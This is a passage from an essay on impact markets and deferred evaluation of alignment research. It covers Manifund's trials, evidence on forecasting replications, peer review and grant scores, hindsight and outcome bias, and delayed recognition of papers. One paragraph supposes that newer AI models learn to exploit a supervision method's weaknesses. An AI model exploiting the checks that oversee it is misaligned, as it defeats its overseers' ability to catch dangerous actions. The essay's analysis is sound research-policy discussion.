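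Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects, valuing them at about $200,000 in total. In the same round, Alexander's direct grants totalled $1.35 million for 33 projects. Manifund had hoped for more interest, and halfway through it gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest. The donor who paid for this added another $5,000, and the volunteers allocated about $17,000 in all, roughly a third of the money raised. They wrote thoughtful comments and mostly enjoyed the work, but some strongly disliked being asked to seek a profit, and many found the auctions and shares confusing.

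Manifund expected the buyers to award their prizes in 2025. That year, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* questioned the buyers' agreement to judge finished projects by the same standards as new applications, as if success had been certain from the beginning. On reflection, Alexander called this "meaningless/underspecified", because the projects would now have a record to judge. A grant committee normally decides whether a plan deserves the sum it asks for, not how much to pay for a particular result. He considered asking expert evaluators what the outcomes were worth, or disguising old projects as new proposals to see how much the evaluators would give them, though he couldn't see how the second option would work.

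In October 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* announced 42 new direct grants and said that Alexander had not yet dealt with the certificates. Manifund's later retrospective doesn't report any payments for the round either. Some certificates may have sold without a public announcement, but the delay was still a problem for investors. They had accepted the risk that their projects would fail, and then also had to wait for Alexander to find time to work out what his promise meant.

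Alexander's reviews of his ordinary grants suggest that the valuations would have been difficult anyway. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025), he reviewed two rounds that had cost about $3 million. One grant supported a survey on trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. The published paper found broad public support for such trials. Alexander liked it but could not tell whether it would change anyone's mind, "even now when we know exactly what the end product was."

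He was most ambivalent about the science grants. Many of the scientists could point to publications, but he found it hard to judge whether anything useful had changed as a result. Lobbying groups impressed him more, though he suspected that lobbyists might just be better at making their work sound successful. Another grant helped someone interview for a professorship. That person now leads AI safety research at a university, but it is unclear how much credit the grant deserves.

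These reviews came only one to three years after the grants, so some of the research may still turn out to be valuable. So far, they suggest that finished work is hard to value, as the Impact Purchase's buyers also found.

### Why Manifund stopped running small trials

Manifund tried several other versions. From November 2023 to February 2024, it paid $16,000 to 12 projects for users of Manifold and made monthly offers for the certificates so founders would not have to wait until the end. Nobody accepted an offer before the final month, because each covered only the work done so far and sellers hoped for more later. The evaluators found the work slow and not much fun, and fewer took part each month. An automated market maker made trading easier, but traders could not bet against a project they did not already own, and prices were too high. The best projects had received no money in advance,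 so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well. In an essay contest on China, no investor showed interest in buying shares of the entries.

By 2026 enthusiasm had faded further. In *What happened to impact markets?*, a co-founder of Manifund recalls proposing a session on the subject at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, and getting no sign-ups.

The retrospective concludes that small trials are not worth the complication. They need investors who can assess unproven projects, but such people are scarce and the sums are too small to pay for their time. In the 2023 round, the average project raised about $1,850, so even an investor who funded a whole project and made a 20% profit would have earned only about $370. The founders, investors and buyers also had to learn an unfamiliar system and then wait, while Manifund had little to do for six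 months after the first round of investment. It used the time to start giving experienced people budgets to award as grants, and this became a larger part of its work. The co-founder hopes that language models will now make it cheaper to price unusual projects.

The retrospective recommends that many founders set up an ordinary company instead, possibly a public benefit corporation, whose directors may pursue a social purpose as well as profit. Charitable funders can buy shares in the company, and other charities can pay for its results through prizes or advance purchase commitments. Company law already covers who owns what and how investors get paid, so nobody has to invent those rules, as they would for certificates.

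This deals with many of the practical difficulties, but shares in a company that does alignment research are still worth something only if somebody will eventually pay for the research or buy the company, and that is the most important difficulty. If the work has no commercial customers, investors depend on a charitable buyer to decide what the results were worth, just as holders of Alexander's certificates do. If the company has customers, it may be tempted to work on what those customers want. Much AI safety work also takes place in non-profits, which cannot sell shares.

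Manifund's co-founder still considers impact markets the best way yet known to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale. Technology markets direct trillions of dollars and many thousands of people without a central planner, and he expects AI companies' success to greatly increase charitable funding. For now, Manifund plans to build demonstrations with imaginary money and publish its estimates of impact, perhaps comparing funders at first rather than individual charities. If donors come to trust the estimates, real purchases could follow.

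Larger scale would probably help with some of what went wrong. Larger rewards could make it worthwhile for investors to study projects carefully, and having several well-funded buyers would make any one buyer's delay less damaging. A commenter on the retrospective points out that the promise of payment still gives people little incentive unless they are confident that good work will be paid for. Scale may also make judging harder. Optimism had far more money than Manifund, but its judges were overwhelmed by applications and could not agree on what they were rewarding.

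## How well can anyone predict later assessments of research?

In the 2023 impact market, investors were poor at predicting what five judges would pay six months later. That was one small trial, but other researchers have compared forecasts with later verdicts on hundreds of papers and more than 100,000 grants. People forecast fairly well when the verdict is soon and precisely defined, but much worse when it is far off or depends on what somebody will find important.

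### Will the result hold up?

A replication repeats a study with new data to see whether the original result appears again. Its outcome is relatively easy to forecast because the organisers fix the test in advance, the answer comes fairly soon, and the original paper contains useful clues, such as the number of participants.

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, set up markets on 44 studies from prominent psychology journals that a large project was repeating. The markets correctly predicted the results of 29 of the 41 replications finished in time (71%), and did better than a survey of the same traders. But only 16 of the 41 succeeded, so predicting failure every time would have been correct in 61% of cases.

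Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, combined these markets with those from three later projects, covering 103 findings in total. In one of these projects, Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen replicated, and the markets predicted the outcome correctly for 18 of the 21. Across all four projects, about half of the findings replicated, and the markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly.

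The markets' advantage over surveys almost disappeared in the combined data, where market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes and average survey answers had a correlation of 0.56. A funder that wants forecasts of this kind may therefore not need a market, and could survey researchers and average their answers instead. However, the people in these surveys knew they would also be trading, which may have made them more careful.

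The largest test came from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, reports that replications succeeded for 151 of 274 claims (55%), drawn from 164 papers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, human forecasts were right 76% of the time when made through structured group assessments and 78% when made through surveys and markets. Both figures come from whichever metric performed best, so they slightly overstate accuracy, but they are well above the roughly 55% from always predicting success.

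Some of the forecasters' mistakes may be mistakes in the verdicts. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, studied the thirteen methods SCORE used to decide whether a replication had succeeded. With typical sample sizes, none could reliably determine this from one original study and one replication. A forecaster who correctly believes that an effect is real will still lose the bet if the replication fails to detect it by chance.

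Replication also tests only whether a finding is true. A result about two small language models could replicate and still be useless for supervising more capable models.

### What will a panel decide?

Forecasting an expert panel is closer to what deferred evaluation requires, because panels also judge how important research is. Britain's Research Excellence Framework (REF) grades the research of university departments, and the grades help determine their public funding. Critics called the 2014 assessment expensive and bureaucratic, so Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues ran a market on the results of 33 chemistry departments to see whether it would provide similar information (*Using Prediction Markets to Forecast Research Evaluations*, 2015). Traders had plenty of evidence, since each department had a long publication record and most had been through earlier assessments.

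Ratings of single papers are harder to predict. Jisc, a British non-profit that provides digital services to universities, ran six markets on the REF ratings of 170 research outputs (Jisc 2022). The traders were academics from the relevant departments at three universities, and their forecasts were more than 70% accurate. For one of the markets, the researchers also trained statistical models on publication metrics. The models were about as accurate as the traders, and the final prices closely matched the models' predictions, so the traders had probably relied partly on the same metrics.

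This is encouraging for a university that wants to predict a panel's verdict cheaply, but less so for a scheme meant to find work that the usual signals miss. If a panel favours papers from famous journals, traders can make money by betting that it will rate those papers highly. Markets on LessWrong posts, which forecast how the site's users will vote in a later review, face the same problem.

### How much do panels agree with one another?

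In 2014 the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions to two independent committees to measure how much a verdict depends on who is judging. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence, who had chaired the selection process, report the results for the 166 papers that completed the experiment. One committee accepted 43 of them and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both. If the committees had chosen at random, they would have agreed on about 11. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, and about half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the review had been rerun, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

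Before the 2014 results came out, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree about 25% of the papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%. The median forecast on a public forecasting site was about 30%. The committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers, or 26%. These forecasts of the overall rate were quite close, although the committees could not agree on which papers to accept. Prices in a research market could be accurate in the same way. If 30% of the works priced at 30 cents turned out well, the prices would be right on average but could still give little help in choosing among those works.

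The two committees' average scores for each paper correlated at 0.55. Under the assumptions in the earlier example about teams of historians, even a perfect forecast of such committees' average scores would correlate at only about 0.74 with the scores of one committee.

### Did the reviewers pick the papers that mattered?

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citation counts of the 414 accepted papers. They used the logarithm of each count so that a few highly cited papers would not dominate the result. Reviewers had given each paper separate scores for quality, potential impact and confidence in their own review.

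| Reviewers' score | Correlation between the two committees | Correlation with later citations (accepted papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Potential impact | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Confidence in the review | 0.39 | 0.25 |

The quality score had the most influence on which papers were accepted but almost no relationship with later citations. The best predictor of citations was the reviewers' confidence, which was not meant to measure the paper. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and also attract more citations.

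Cortes and Lawrence then searched for the 1,264 rejected papers and found 680, many at other good conferences. For those 680, the correlation between quality scores and citations was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

### How selection hides skill

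That conclusion may be too harsh, because studying only the accepted papers removes most of the differences in score. If a university admits only applicants who scored above 90 in an entrance exam, their scores will hardly predict their final grades, since a 92 and a 94 mean nearly the same thing. The exam could still have been very good at separating those students from the applicants who scored 40.

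A rough calculation shows how much this matters for NeurIPS. Suppose the correlation between quality scores and later citations was 0.3 among all submissions, both follow a bell curve, and the conference accepted the quarter of papers with the highest scores. The correlation should then fall to about 0.22 among the rejected papers and 0.15 among the accepted ones. The figure for rejected papers matches what Cortes and Lawrence found, but they found only 0.05 for accepted papers, about two standard errors lower than this calculation predicts. Selection can therefore explain much of the difference between the two groups, but the reviewers may also have been worse at judging the best papers. Selection also explains why the quality score looks so bad beside the other two scores, since the conference selected papers mainly on quality and so reduced the variation in that score the most.

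The correlation looks strong when the two groups are combined, but this does not solve the problem, because acceptance itself probably brings citations. Accepted papers appeared earlier and had a large audience at the conference, so a high score could lead to more citations even if the reviewers had no foresight. To separate the reviewers' foresight from the effect of acceptance, a conference could accept a few papers by lottery from across the whole range of scores and track their citations. This would hurt the conference's prestige, though it might be willing to do it for a small number of places.

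### The dispute over grant scores

The same problem underlies a disagreement about the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. NIH panels score each application, and the agency converts the score to a percentile, where lower is better. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha analysed more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 and found that grants with better scores consistently produced more publications and citations. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations.

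Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because the NIH had become much more selective and many of the grants in the original analysis had scores that would no longer be funded. Within that group, the percentile explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, choosing by score would identify the more cited one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

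Both results can be true because they concern different questions. Li and Agha's analysis is better evidence on whether panels can tell strong proposals from weak ones at all. Fang and colleagues address the harder choice that a selective funder faces, between proposals that all look good. Both analyses cover only funded projects, a limitation that *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015) discusses. If the correction from the NeurIPS example also applies here, a correlation of about 0.09 among the best-scored grants would correspond to about 0.19 among all applications, which is still weak.

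Scores that only weakly predict citations could still help a funder that makes thousands of grants, though they would be of little use for judging any one applicant. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, a score ten percentile points better went with about 96 extra citations on average, and the median grant had about 128. The scores explain so little of the variation because individual grants differ by far more than 96 citations.

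Part of this relationship may reflect when grants were awarded rather than the panels' skill. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while the NIH was becoming more selective, so later grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. Fang and colleagues mention this possibility, but note that the year of the award made no difference to the result in the earlier analysis. They suggest that panels could identify the best fifth of applications and choose among them by lottery.

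Citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's value because they only measure attention. Reviewers who are poor at predicting citations might be better at predicting how Hanson's historians would grade the work, but nobody has tested this because those grades don't exist.

### Predicting effects that take years to appear

Studies of social programmes offer a cleaner test, because randomised experiments measure what a programme caused. In *Forecasting Social Science* (2025), DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger, but forecasters generally overestimated the effects. Academics were only slightly more accurate than other forecasters.

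Most of those results arrived fairly soon. The economist David Rhys Bernard wanted to test how well people could predict effects many years ahead, without waiting that long for the answer. He found seven randomised experiments that were about to produce results from five to ten years after they began, but had published only early results, typically from about two years in. A forecast of a ten-year result was therefore in effect an eight-year forecast that he could check within months, as he explains in Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*.

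Bernard's study was one of the 18 projects in the 2023 impact market, where investors paid $3,000 for their shares and got back $2,000. The study became the 2024 preprint *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects*, which uses 25,980 forecasts from 511 people: academics, experienced forecasters with good track records, and members of the public.

The academics and the experienced forecasters both did better than the public. The experienced forecasters also beat the academics when Bernard scored the whole range of outcomes people considered possible, but the two groups did not differ significantly when he scored only their central estimates. The experienced forecasters seem to have done better because they were more realistic about how wrong they might be, although every group was overconfident. Neither group of experts consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. Giving people advice about forecasting,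 or more details about the experiment and where it took place, did not detectably help.

Bernard, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, found that forecasters "strongly overestimate the strength of the relationship between short and long-run outcomes", which is especially important for deferred evaluation. Suppose a tutoring programme raises test scores by ten points after two years, and similar programmes usually keep three of those points after ten years. A forecaster who expects eight to remain will greatly overvalue the early success.

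Alignment researchers could easily make the same mistake. A method that performs well on today's models, or that several companies adopt within two years, looks like a good candidate for a prize in 2036. Investors who rely on early adoption, the test in FutureSearch's grant forecasts, may pay too much for fashionable methods and too little for those that are slow to catch on. Seven social experiments cannot show how large this error would be in alignment research, where results on today's systems may be an even poorer guide to results on later ones.

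Bernard's experience also shows that good forecasters are scarce. He was 75% confident that he could recruit 30 of them at $50 an hour, but he fell well short and spent only $1,100 of his $3,000. He said he would offer at least $100 an hour next time.

### Can AI systems do better?

SCORE also tested automated forecasts. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that used simulated markets, measurable features of papers, and the structure of the papers' arguments. The systems were designed to predict what human experts would think, so there was little reason to expect them to do better than the experts. They reproduced the spread of the experts' opinions to some extent but could not predict which claims would replicate.

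More recent language models have done much better on a different task. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans economists had registered before running their experiments and asked them to predict the results. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which forecast 862 results from 21 papers released in or after May 2026.

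Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations, a unit that makes different outcomes comparable. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which would be less than one point on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points. A simple benchmark that predicted the average effect found in the other papers had a median error of 0.082. The model's average squared error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, was about 39% lower than the benchmark's.

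The models also estimated their own uncertainty well. Vivalt asked each for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. For GPT-5.1, the oldest, the figure was only 65%. Wider ranges usually came with larger errors, so a funder could see which forecasts to trust less.

A model that has already been exposed to a paper's results can appear to predict them, a problem called *leakage*. To prevent this, Vivalt had each model forecast only papers released after the model's training data ended, and gave none of them web access. Vivalt also checked talks, abstracts, CVs and news reports for earlier disclosures, and excluded any paper whose findings had come out too early. The models were also asked whether they remembered any results. They answered no for the papers in the study but yes for some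 of the excluded results, which suggests that the question worked at least some of the time.

Leakage should make a model's forecasts unusually accurate for a few papers. Vivalt removed the papers that each model forecast most accurately, up to half of the sample, and the models still did better than the benchmark on the rest. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain most of their success.

The selection of questions is a bigger limitation. The registered plans yielded 14,103 questions, but most had no clear match in the finished papers, so only about a tenth reached the main sample. Nobody can tell how well the models would have predicted the results that economists never reported. Vivalt also chose experiments with detailed plans, and models tended to do better when the plans were longer. The study compares the models with simple benchmarks, not with human experts answering the same questions.

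Choosing ambitious research also requires more than a good central estimate. Vivalt ranked the questions by each model's mean forecast, and then by the 90th percentile, which the result had a one in ten chance of exceeding by the model's forecast. Switching to the 90th percentile would replace between 21% and 40% of the questions in the top tenth. A funder looking for rare breakthroughs might prefer that ranking, but some results have a high 90th percentile only because the experiment is small and its estimate is noisy.

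All these forecasts concern effects that somebody was already planning to measure, so none requires the model to predict what a future panel will value. Testing a ten-year forecast is also much harder, because training text from 2026 may already describe how research from 2016 turned out. Researchers could train a model only on older text, but it would probably be less capable. They could instead follow Bernard's design and have current models forecast the later, still unpublished results of long-running experiments. This would at least show whether AI systems also give too much weight to early success.

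### What should investors expect ten years ahead?

There is little direct evidence on forecasts over ten years or more. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, reviewed past attempts and found that there was usually no benchmark to compare them with, and that forecasters' incentives to be accurate were weak or unclear. The best guide is therefore studies over shorter periods, where correlations were nearly 0.6 for replications but roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for citations several years later.

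The strength of that correlation determines how large a retro funder's payments must be. Suppose a panel in 2036 will reward the best tenth of projects, and investors back the tenth that they think most promising. Each project costs $10,000. If forecasts and verdicts both follow a bell curve, the break-even rule for certificates gives these figures, ignoring the cost of waiting:

| Correlation between forecast and verdict | Chance that a backed project wins | Payment investors need per winner |
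|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $100,000 |
| 0.1 | 13% | $75,000 |
| 0.3 | 22% | $46,000 |
| 0.6 | 39% | $26,000 |

For conceptual alignment research, 0.3 is probably optimistic for the typical investor. Citations depend on an existing community whose tastes reviewers know, whereas a verdict in 2036 would depend on AI systems that nobody has built and on judges who might disagree as much as the NeurIPS committees did. A few people may predict much better than the typical investor, but an impact market has to identify them before their first ten-year forecasts resolve, and a good record on questions that resolve within a year may not carry over to ten-year forecasts.

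Weak forecasts are still useful for some decisions. A foundation that makes a hundred grants would do noticeably better using forecasts that have a correlation of 0.3 with later assessments than choosing at random. It could also use forecasts to rule out the weakest proposals, since NeurIPS reviewers seem to have recognised the weakest papers more easily than the strongest. It would be much harder to justify denying one researcher a job because a market gives their work a 15% chance of a good verdict and a rival's work 25%.

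Funders can get more reliable forecasts by asking about something nearer and more definite. For example, forecasters could probably predict whether a supervision method will still work on models released in 2028 better than they could predict a panel's opinion of it in 2036. The funder would then have to decide how strongly success in 2028 is linked to the method's eventual worth, and Bernard's forecasters overestimated this kind of link.

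## Would later judges, human or AI, know better?

A forecast of what a panel will say in 2036 is useful only if that panel will judge better than people can today. It will have the advantage of seeing which methods worked on the systems that developers went on to build, and which rival approaches failed. It may also have better tools, such as ways of reading a network's internal activity that nobody has in 2026.

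Other information will have disappeared. By 2036 the researchers may have forgotten which options they rejected and why, and a choice that was hard on the evidence of 2026 may look obvious. If the panel only has to judge how useful a method proved, it can mostly ignore these problems. But it needs the missing information to estimate counterfactual impact, and to tell good decisions from lucky ones if a funder wants to know whose judgement to back.

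### Knowing how it turned out

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) reports experiments on how knowing an outcome changes people's view of the past. Students in Israel read 150-word accounts of real events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence giving the outcome, which was different for each group and false for three of them.

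Students who were not told the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average. Those who read that the British had won put it at 57%, although the instructions asked everyone to judge from the account. In all 24 such comparisons, reporting an outcome made it seem more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled its odds. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale of relevance, one class rated this detail 5.8 after reading of a British victory and 4.1 after reading of a Gurka victory.

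Some of this could be reasonable, since someone who hears that the Gurkas won has learned something about mountain warfare. Fischhoff therefore asked another class to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who had not read an ending did. When a third class guessed how those students would answer, their guesses were 8.7 points too high. People could not set aside what they knew, whether they were answering for themselves or for others.

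FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three later attempts to repeat the work, with mixed results. A 2021 study with 890 participants repeated the second experiment and found a clear bias, but attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. One failure would be weak evidence, but two out of three are a good reason to be unsure how large the bias is.

Even a moderate bias could matter to a funder. A supervision method with a 10% chance of being worth $10 million is a bet worth $1 million. If knowing the outcome doubles the odds a judge gives that outcome in retrospect, a judge who has seen the method succeed would put its original chance of success at 18% and value the bet at $1.8 million. A judge who has seen it fail would put the chance at 5% and value the bet at about $530,000.

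Hindsight can also work against the researcher. If a discovery now seems almost inevitable, the panel will assume somebody else would soon have made it and underestimate its counterfactual impact.

### When a good result flatters the decision

Fischhoff's students misjudged how likely an outcome had been. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked whether a result changes people's opinion of a decision even when they know the odds. Twenty students rated decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but kills 8% of patients. The decision scored 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

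Across all the matched cases, students rated successes 0.7 points higher than failures. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have affected their ratings, and seven said no. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successes higher.

The bias also appeared with simple gambles, where the decision-maker could not have had private information. In one example, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, raters gave his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's outcome affected the ratings even when he turned it down. Taking the $200 scored 15.1 if he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 if he would have won.

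The last experiment is the closest to choosing whom to fund. Students imagined a classmate choosing which decks to draw cards from on behalf of both of them, with each winning $20 for a red card. In one version, the classmate first drew from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is short of red ones. Yet the students tended to reward the worse decision, which was to switch after a win. When both draws lost, 12 of 29 students became less willing to let the classmate choose for them again, and only three became more willing. When both draws won, 13 of 29 became more willing and one became less so.

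Baron and Hershey suggest several reasons why people judge decisions by their results. In ordinary life people rarely know what a decision-maker knew, so a bad result is reasonable evidence of a bad decision, and they keep using this rule even after learning everything relevant. A result also draws attention to the arguments it supports, as when a patient's death during surgery makes the risk of death hard to overlook. The experiments supported this second explanation for only some of the cases. A few students thought that good luck was a lasting trait of some doctors.

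The evidence for outcome bias is stronger than the evidence for hindsight bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people and found effects of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The original students had rated both versions of each case, and many remembered their earlier answer, which probably reduced the difference between their two ratings. In the new study each person saw only one version, as a panel would. Even people who said outcomes should not count showed an effect of 0.64.

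Warning the panel is therefore unlikely to be enough. Baron and Hershey recommend reviewing bad results from the decision-maker's point of view at the time, which is much easier if somebody wrote that view down. A commentary on medical errors, printed with Fischhoff's paper, cites a warning that reviewers who know the outcome overlook the dilemmas and uncertainties staff faced. A funder could ask each research team in 2026 for a page listing the alternatives it considered, its reasons for rejecting them and its estimate of the chance of success. Some of the judges in 2036 could then rate the decision from that page before learning the result. This would work best for obscure projects, because everyone in the field will already know how the famous ones turned out.

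### How late can recognition come?

A panel that waits longer will usually have better evidence, but nobody can say in advance how long is enough. Biologists took three decades to accept Gregor Mendel's work on heredity. *Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* (2019) lists some recognised causes of such delays: a conservative community, errors of judgement, and a discipline not yet mature enough to use the result. Researchers who study citations use the term *sleeping beauty* for a paper that goes unnoticed for years and then becomes popular.

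Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured the delay for 22 million papers. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its best year. The score adds up how far the paper fell short of that line in each year before the peak:

B = sum of (line − actual citations) ÷ (actual citations, or 1 if there were none)

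A paper with no citations until its tenth year, when it gets 20, scores 90. If its citations had risen by two a year to the same peak, it would score zero. Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers, so they regard delayed recognition as a matter of degree. Long delays are still unusual, and a score of about 33 puts a paper in the top 1%.

The extreme cases waited a very long time:

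| Paper | Published | Citations took off | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson, on what became principal component analysis, a standard way of simplifying data | 1901 | 2002 | 101 years |
| Freundlich, on how substances in a solution stick to surfaces | 1906 | 2002 | 96 years |
| Wilson, on the margin of error for a proportion | 1927 | 1999 | 72 years |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, on whether quantum mechanics is complete | 1935 | 1994 | 59 years |
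| Hummers and Offeman, on making graphite oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 49 years |

Each of the 15 highest-scoring papers went at least 46 years before it was widely cited, so a panel that relied on citations after ten or even thirty years would have missed them all. But these are 15 papers out of 22 million. About 86% of papers with a positive score had passed their citation peak and fallen to half of it or less by the end of the study. Van Raan's *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) cites an earlier finding that a paper's chance of becoming widely cited falls steeply the longer it goes almost uncited. So for most papers, waiting a few more decades would not change a verdict based on citations.

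Citation counts can also mislead, however late they are taken. Ke and colleagues left out the 12.8 million papers in their database that nobody had cited, over a third of the total. Some of those may have deserved attention and never received it. Researchers had taken up other ideas long before they cited the original papers often. Statisticians were using principal component analysis decades before 2002, and physicists argued about the Einstein paper from the year it came out. Fame can distort the count too. *Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* describes a physics paper that became a standard example of a sleeping beauty in 2004, after which researchers in fields as distant as marketing cited it when they wrote about sleeping beauties.

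The choice of judges matters as well as the date. For about 80% of the thousand highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines, so a panel drawn from the original field might not have known how useful the work had become. One example is Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of how a small group split in two. Almost nobody noticed it for about 30 years, until network researchers adopted his data as a standard test for their methods. Its value turned out to be high, but Zachary could hardly have planned for this, so a funder looking for people with foresight would learn little from his success.

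### Why success may not settle the question for alignment

Alignment methods also have to work on AI systems that keep changing. Suppose developers rely on a supervision method from 2028 to 2032, then find that newer models have learned to exploit its weaknesses. A panel judging the method in 2031 would probably call it a foundation of safe AI, while one in 2036 might call it a dead end or blame it for making people overconfident. The method was useful for four years either way, so the rules should state which years count.

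It can also be hard to tell how much credit each safeguard deserves. Suppose a developer uses two safeguards, each of which independently stops 90% of dangerous actions. With one, 10% of these actions get through, and with both, 1% do. Removing either safeguard would let through another 9% of the actions, so each has a counterfactual impact of 9 percentage points. Together they stop 99%, but a panel that pays the team behind each safeguard for its own counterfactual impact would pay for only 18 of those 99 points. This is the reverse of Christiano's double-counting problem. The panel would also need to know what each safeguard does alone, and no responsible developer would switch one off on a dangerous system to measure that.

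*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) illustrates these difficulties. In RLHF, people compare or rate an AI's answers, and developers use the ratings to train it. Christiano helped develop it at OpenAI as a first step towards harder alignment problems, and it was later used in ChatGPT. Few pieces of alignment research have had such a visible result. Yet when Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, soon after ChatGPT came out, commenters argued about whether it had done more harm than good.

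One critic credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. The critic thought this had set off a race between Microsoft and Google and sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano replied that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. He thought people were impressed mainly because they had not noticed how much language models had improved and could now try one easily. Part of the disagreement disappeared when the two compared figures. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, highly capable AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. But the critic thought this $10 billion would do three to five times as much to hasten such systems as most other investment in AI.

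Microsoft then released a chatbot that became known as Sydney, and the critic judged it too badly behaved to be a viable product. The critic believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, which would make it a natural comparison, but based this on another commenter's guess. When analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, the critic raised the estimate of its impact by half. Others compared two earlier OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, but OpenAI might also have trained them on different data.

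Everyone in this argument knew that ChatGPT was a success, but they disagreed about what would have happened without RLHF and whether faster progress in AI was good. A panel that could see the companies' internal comparisons might be able to answer the first question, but waiting alone won't settle it. The answer to the second depends partly on how AI development turns out, so the verdict on RLHF could change again.

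### Which alignment work leaves a record?

Some kinds of alignment research will be much easier to judge later than others:

| Kind of work | What later evidence can show | What may stay unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A tool for testing AI systems | Who used it, and on which systems | Private use, and what people would have used instead |
| A prediction of a failure | Whether the failure appeared | Whether a warning was right if developers acted on it |
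| A theorem | Whether real systems meet its assumptions | Whether it influenced how anyone built them |
| A training method | Whether developers still use it | How much it added to the other safeguards |
| A negative result | Whether others confirmed it | How many doomed projects it prevented |
| A conceptual argument | Whether people cite it | Whose plans it changed |

A theorem needs the least waiting, since mathematicians, or a computer if the proof is in a suitable form, can check it straight away. Finding out whether its assumptions describe any system that people build takes longer. Specific predictions can be nearly as clear. For example, Burns and colleagues suggest that future models may find it easy to copy their supervisors' errors, which researchers could test on each new generation. But if developers change their training methods because of a warning, the failure may never appear,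 and the researcher who gave the warning will look mistaken. This problem is most serious for work that prevents a catastrophe.

Conceptual arguments are the hardest case. A good one may change how a few people at an AI company think, and ten years later everyone in the field may take the idea for granted without knowing where it came from. A retro funder that relied on public records would pay too much for tools and too little for ideas, even though deferral is most needed for conceptual work. The funder could ask developers in confidence which ideas shaped their systems, but they might not remember, and their answers would be open to the hindsight bias that Fischhoff measured. Evidence of an idea's influence may survive in drafts, code and messages, but there would be far too much for a human panel to read.

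### Letting a future AI decide

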